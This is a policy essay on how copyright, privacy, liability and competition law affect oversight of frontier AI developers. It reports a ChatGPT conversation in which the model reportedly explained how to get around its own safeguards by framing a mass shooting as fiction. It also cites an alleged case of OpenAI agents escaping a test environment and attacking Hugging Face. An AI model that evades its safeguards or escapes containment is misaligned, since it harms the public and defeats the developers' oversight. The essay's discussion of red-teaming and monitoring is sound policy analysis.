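Concentration does not solve this problem, because four developers that can easily agree on safety can also easily agree on prices, which gives competition authorities good reason to be suspicious. A pact among small developers would worry the authorities less, but it would not slow development of the most advanced models. Congress could avoid the dilemma by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Amodei's proposed waiting period would work this way with any number of developers.

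### Capture, dependence and shared failures

Concentration makes inspection easier, but it also makes regulatory capture more likely. Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Suppose a lenient safety rule is worth $1 billion a year to AI developers as a group. Four equal firms would each gain $250 million and have a strong reason to lobby for the rule, whereas a hundred equal firms would each gain only $10 million and would rather let the others pay the lobbyists.

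Anthropic has already drafted federal legislation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the leaked draft was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei also supports mandatory testing and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, both of which would constrain Anthropic, so the draft does not prove regulatory capture. But regulators who know less than the companies may have to rely on them for the details of any rule, and a startup is unlikely to write a competing bill.

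Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating the makers of the most advanced models somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety and reliability. They also argue that a producer with less competition may take more account of the harm its models could cause. However, a regulator can fine a city's only power company but can hardly shut it down. Similarly, if hospitals and government offices all relied on one developer's model, withdrawing it would cause immediate harm, so officials might tolerate a danger they would not accept from a smaller supplier.

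Vipra and Korinek also warn that one flaw can spread through the whole economy if everyone uses the same model. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance a year of shipping a model with a serious hidden flaw. With ten independent developers of equal size, a tenth of customers would be affected about once a decade, whereas with one developer, all customers would be affected about once a century. The average damage is the same, but society can recover much more easily from the smaller failures. Real developers are less independent because they train on much of the same data, so extra developers would give less protection than the example suggests.

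Concentrating frontier AI development in very few companies would also leave a few executives in charge of a dangerous technology. Inspectors could watch them closely, but if the inspectors missed something, no rival would have a comparable model to detect or defend against misuse.

### Size thresholds in safety laws

Current safety laws rely on dangerous models coming from large developers. California's SB 53 has a $500 million revenue threshold and covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

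These thresholds spare small developers most of the cost, and they work well as long as only large training runs produce dangerous capabilities. But the compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. If it fell threefold a year (an assumed rate), the compute needed for a capability that first appeared in a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would fall to California's threshold after one year and to the EU's after just over three. After that, a developer could train a model with the same dangerous capability without triggering either threshold.

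Where copyright or privacy law kept small developers from catching up with the frontier, it would help these thresholds cover the models they were meant for. But an exempt developer could still start from an open-weight model that someone else had paid to train. Lawmakers could instead base the duties on what a model can do in tests. That would cover a dangerous model from a company of any size, but someone would have to test small developers' models too, which would make the shortage of skilled inspectors matter much more.

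## Effects on oversight that do not depend on market structure

Copyright, privacy and liability law also affect what a developer records about its models, how long it keeps those records and who gets to see them, regardless of how many frontier developers there are.

### What developers reveal about training data

A developer that names the books and websites it trained on gives their owners evidence for a lawsuit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes developers' secrecy about training data partly to copyright litigation. The index scores 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. On average, the companies earned 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired their data and 15% for describing the data itself, such as its size and languages. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed.

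Copyright can't fully explain the companies' secrecy about training data, because they earned only 26% of the points for disclosing computing power, which carries no copyright risk. Competition probably explains much of the secrecy about both. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but 55 of the 100 questions were new, so the fall doesn't prove that developers became more secretive, although some did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before.

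The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum contents, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The table shows the tracker's grades for one recent model from each developer beside the index scores, which cover older models.

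| Developer | Index score for data acquisition, 2025 | Grade for transparency of EU summary | Grade for usefulness of EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 25% | C | D+ |
| Google | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 33% | C | D+ |
| xAI | 0% | C | C |
| DeepSeek | 17% | D+ | D+ |
| IBM | 100% | No summary found | No summary found |

The law seems to have led even the most secretive companies, such as xAI, to disclose some information. IBM's entry may be blank only because the lab missed the company's summaries, which the lab says are very hard to find. Small developers of open models, such as Pleias in France, received the best grades.

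The summaries' omissions fit the theory that lawsuits encourage secrecy. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. No summary mentioned the data sources at issue in pending lawsuits. A similar California law has produced equally vague disclosures so far, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

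This secrecy probably does only modest damage to the oversight of dangerous capabilities. An inspector checking whether a model can help design a pathogen will learn more from testing it than from a list of the websites in its training data. The more serious gap is that none of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a model solved a problem or already had the answer in its training data.

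A lawsuit can also give a few outsiders access to the data. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* mentions that the company gave the New York Times's side machines on which to examine its data. But the publishers were looking for their own articles, and they say OpenAI made even that difficult. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they asked the judge to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted chat logs and had spent two years concealing tools that could search its training data.

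### What comes out in court

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Discovery can produce records that a developer would never publish and that a government without legal powers over the developer can't get.

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and the shooter had opened another. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province sued in California in September, as did victims and their families.

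On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed and ordered most of them released on December 8. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and a US law on stored communications, but Corley found it hadn't shown that either justified secrecy. Advice on making explosives and other weapons will stay sealed for now, which is sensible because publishing it could help another attacker.

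However, the public could already read some of the conversations in the magazine Mother Jones, including one that reportedly contained ChatGPT's instructions for getting around its own safeguards by calling a mass shooting fictional. Corley cited this earlier coverage as a reason not to seal the rest. The public can learn from chat logs what a model produced, but not what its developer knew about the danger.

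A trial could reveal how a company tested its chatbot, but a settlement usually prevents one. The January settlement with Character.AI and Google ended five cases in four states, according to ABC17 News. The families avoided years of litigation, but the public lost its chance to hear the companies' engineers testify about their testing.

OpenAI would find it harder to end all its cases this way. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against the company in a single day in October. A state can also insist on publishing documents as part of a settlement, while a family may care more about compensation or privacy.

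Discovery is also limited to the subject of the lawsuit. In September, a court unsealed internal messages in the Times case. *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft employees had warned internally that their products could replace journalism. These warnings help the publishers, but they do not show whether a model can attack a power grid.

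If California's suit over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face reaches discovery, the state could demand the monitoring records and incident reports that outside evaluators now see only with a developer's consent. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped its testing environment, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. No court has tested these allegations.

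Discovery helps oversight, but usually late, because someone has to suffer harm first. By the time a judge releases the documents, the developer may have replaced the model several times.

### How long to keep conversations

In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete. The duty to save new conversations ended that September. OpenAI says the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The company eventually had to provide 20 million, after removing identifying details. Anthropic had agreed to hand over five million in a different case.

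The judge wanted to preserve evidence of copying, but old conversations can also be evidence of misuse. Suppose someone spends six months asking a chatbot about poisons, and the developer deletes every conversation after 30 days. A reviewer who notices the last question can read only the final month of conversations, which may look harmless on their own.

The GDPR lets an organization keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. A developer would struggle to justify storing a billion people's conversations forever to catch a few criminals, but it could more easily justify keeping those that an automated filter has flagged. It also needs to keep some information about the people it bans, because it can't recognize a returning user if it has erased every trace of the first account. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders and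 to refer threats to the police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

Someone may also have to read the flagged conversations, which creates another legal risk. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations, and that employees of outside companies read millions of chats without users' consent. If the users win, developers might review fewer conversations. But the complaint is about deception and consent, so developers could avoid much of this risk by telling users plainly that people may read their chats.

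Privacy law probably makes misuse somewhat harder to detect, but weak privacy protection could too. A user who expects a developer to store and read everything they type can download an open-weight model instead, and then the developer has no logs of their use.

### Legal risks for outside testers

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer usually test its closed models through an ordinary account. The terms of service often forbid bypassing safeguards, which testers have to try to do. In late 2023, Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen, who was working with the researcher Gary Marcus to show that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films. Their work concerned copyright, but a developer could similarly ban someone testing whether a model would help with weapons.

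Researchers also worried about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in 2024 researchers asked for one covering tests of AI systems for harmful or undesirable outputs. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that the lack of clear legal protection was likely to discourage good-faith research, and cited an open letter with many signatories. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises the office, supported enabling the research.

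The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the main reason was that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the office found too little evidence that the law had deterred anyone. An official stressed that the refusal was not a judgment on the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

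Although the Copyright Office refused the exemption, its reasoning helped researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, that reasoning clarified that their testing techniques do not violate Section 1201. A tester who tries clever prompts faces little risk under that law, but the developer can still close the tester's account or sue for breach of contract. The next round of exemptions, due in 2027, couldn't change that, but Congress could by protecting good-faith testers from both account closures and contract lawsuits.

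So contracts hinder outside research more than copyright law does. This problem is limited to closed models, since anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can test it without an account, but most of the strongest models are closed.

### Does liability lead to more testing or fewer records?

The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to find dangerous flaws before their customers do, but also a reason not to write down what they find, because an email warning of a danger can be strong evidence for a plaintiff.

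An example with invented numbers shows when each reason outweighs the other. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious flaw, which a $1 million test would find. If the flaw goes unnoticed, the developer will owe $50 million in damages. If the developer finds the flaw and releases the model anyway, punitive damages will raise the total to $150 million.

If a repair costs $20 million, the expected cost of testing is $3 million, which includes $1 million for the test and a 10% chance of paying for the repair. The expected cost of not testing is $5 million, so the developer tests. But if a repair costs $60 million, the expected cost of testing rises to $7 million, and the developer does not test. A court could change this by punishing a failure to test as severely as ignoring a known flaw. The expected cost of not testing would then be $15 million, and the developer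 would test in both cases.

The EU's new product liability rules make it harder for developers to keep quiet about dangers, since they don't excuse ignorance of a known danger. Safety laws that require large developers to write risk assessments, such as California's SB 53, have the same effect. Developers can still choose how candid to be in everything else they write.

Evidence on what developers do is thin, partly because researchers can't observe memos that were never written. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies in their index published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. They suggest that reporting risks could invite lawsuits. Marketing explains the gap at least as well, since customers want to know what a model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the four that published risk results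 despite the threat of lawsuits, but the index covers models from before most of the chatbot suits.

The best documented example of liability discouraging records is still in cyber insurance, where lawyers kept investigators' findings from the attacked companies. AI developers could draw a similar lesson from the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI is in a difficult position partly because it had noticed and banned the shooter's first account. A company that never looked might have had less to explain. OpenAI instead promised more detection, which is the better response, but it did so under intense public pressure.

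California's suit over the Hugging Face attack could discourage developers from testing for dangerous capabilities. The state criticizes OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during experiments, but developers sometimes have to do that to learn the worst a model can do. If a court treated removing safeguards as careless in itself, developers might run fewer of the most informative tests. The state has a stronger argument about poor containment and monitoring. A ruling limited to those failures would give developers a reason to build safer test environments without discouraging the tests.

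Liability probably leads developers to test more for flaws that are cheap to fix. Getting them to test for flaws that are expensive to fix may require a duty to test and keep records.

### Does removing protected data remove dangerous knowledge?

If a court ordered OpenAI to train a new model without the Times's articles, the model would answer questions about the news less well, but questions about pathogens almost as well. Copyright doesn't cover facts, and much of what is known about dangerous viruses also appears in openly licensed papers and in reports by US government scientists, which have no copyright in the United States. Privacy law removes even less of this information, because deleting the authors' names from a laboratory protocol doesn't change its instructions.

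The two overlap most in paywalled science. Pirate libraries such as Anna's Archive hold research papers as well as novels, so a developer that stopped using these libraries would lose some detailed descriptions of laboratory methods. But it could buy access to many of them from publishers. In 2024, the owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its material for an initial payment of about $10 million.

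Removing training data can limit a model's dangerous capabilities if developers choose the data for that purpose. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of a training set and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model that can search the web might find what its developer had removed.

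A copyright rule would determine which documents developers can train on by owner rather than by subject. If 1,000 documents explain a dangerous technique and the owners of 700 refuse to license them, a developer may still train on the other 300, which could easily be enough for a model to learn the technique. Hacking skill would be even harder to remove, because it depends on the same programming ability that customers pay for.

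Copyright law could still help with filtering indirectly. A developer that has to trace the owner of every document needs a catalog of its training data, and it could search that catalog for dangerous biology, though copyright law doesn't require it to.
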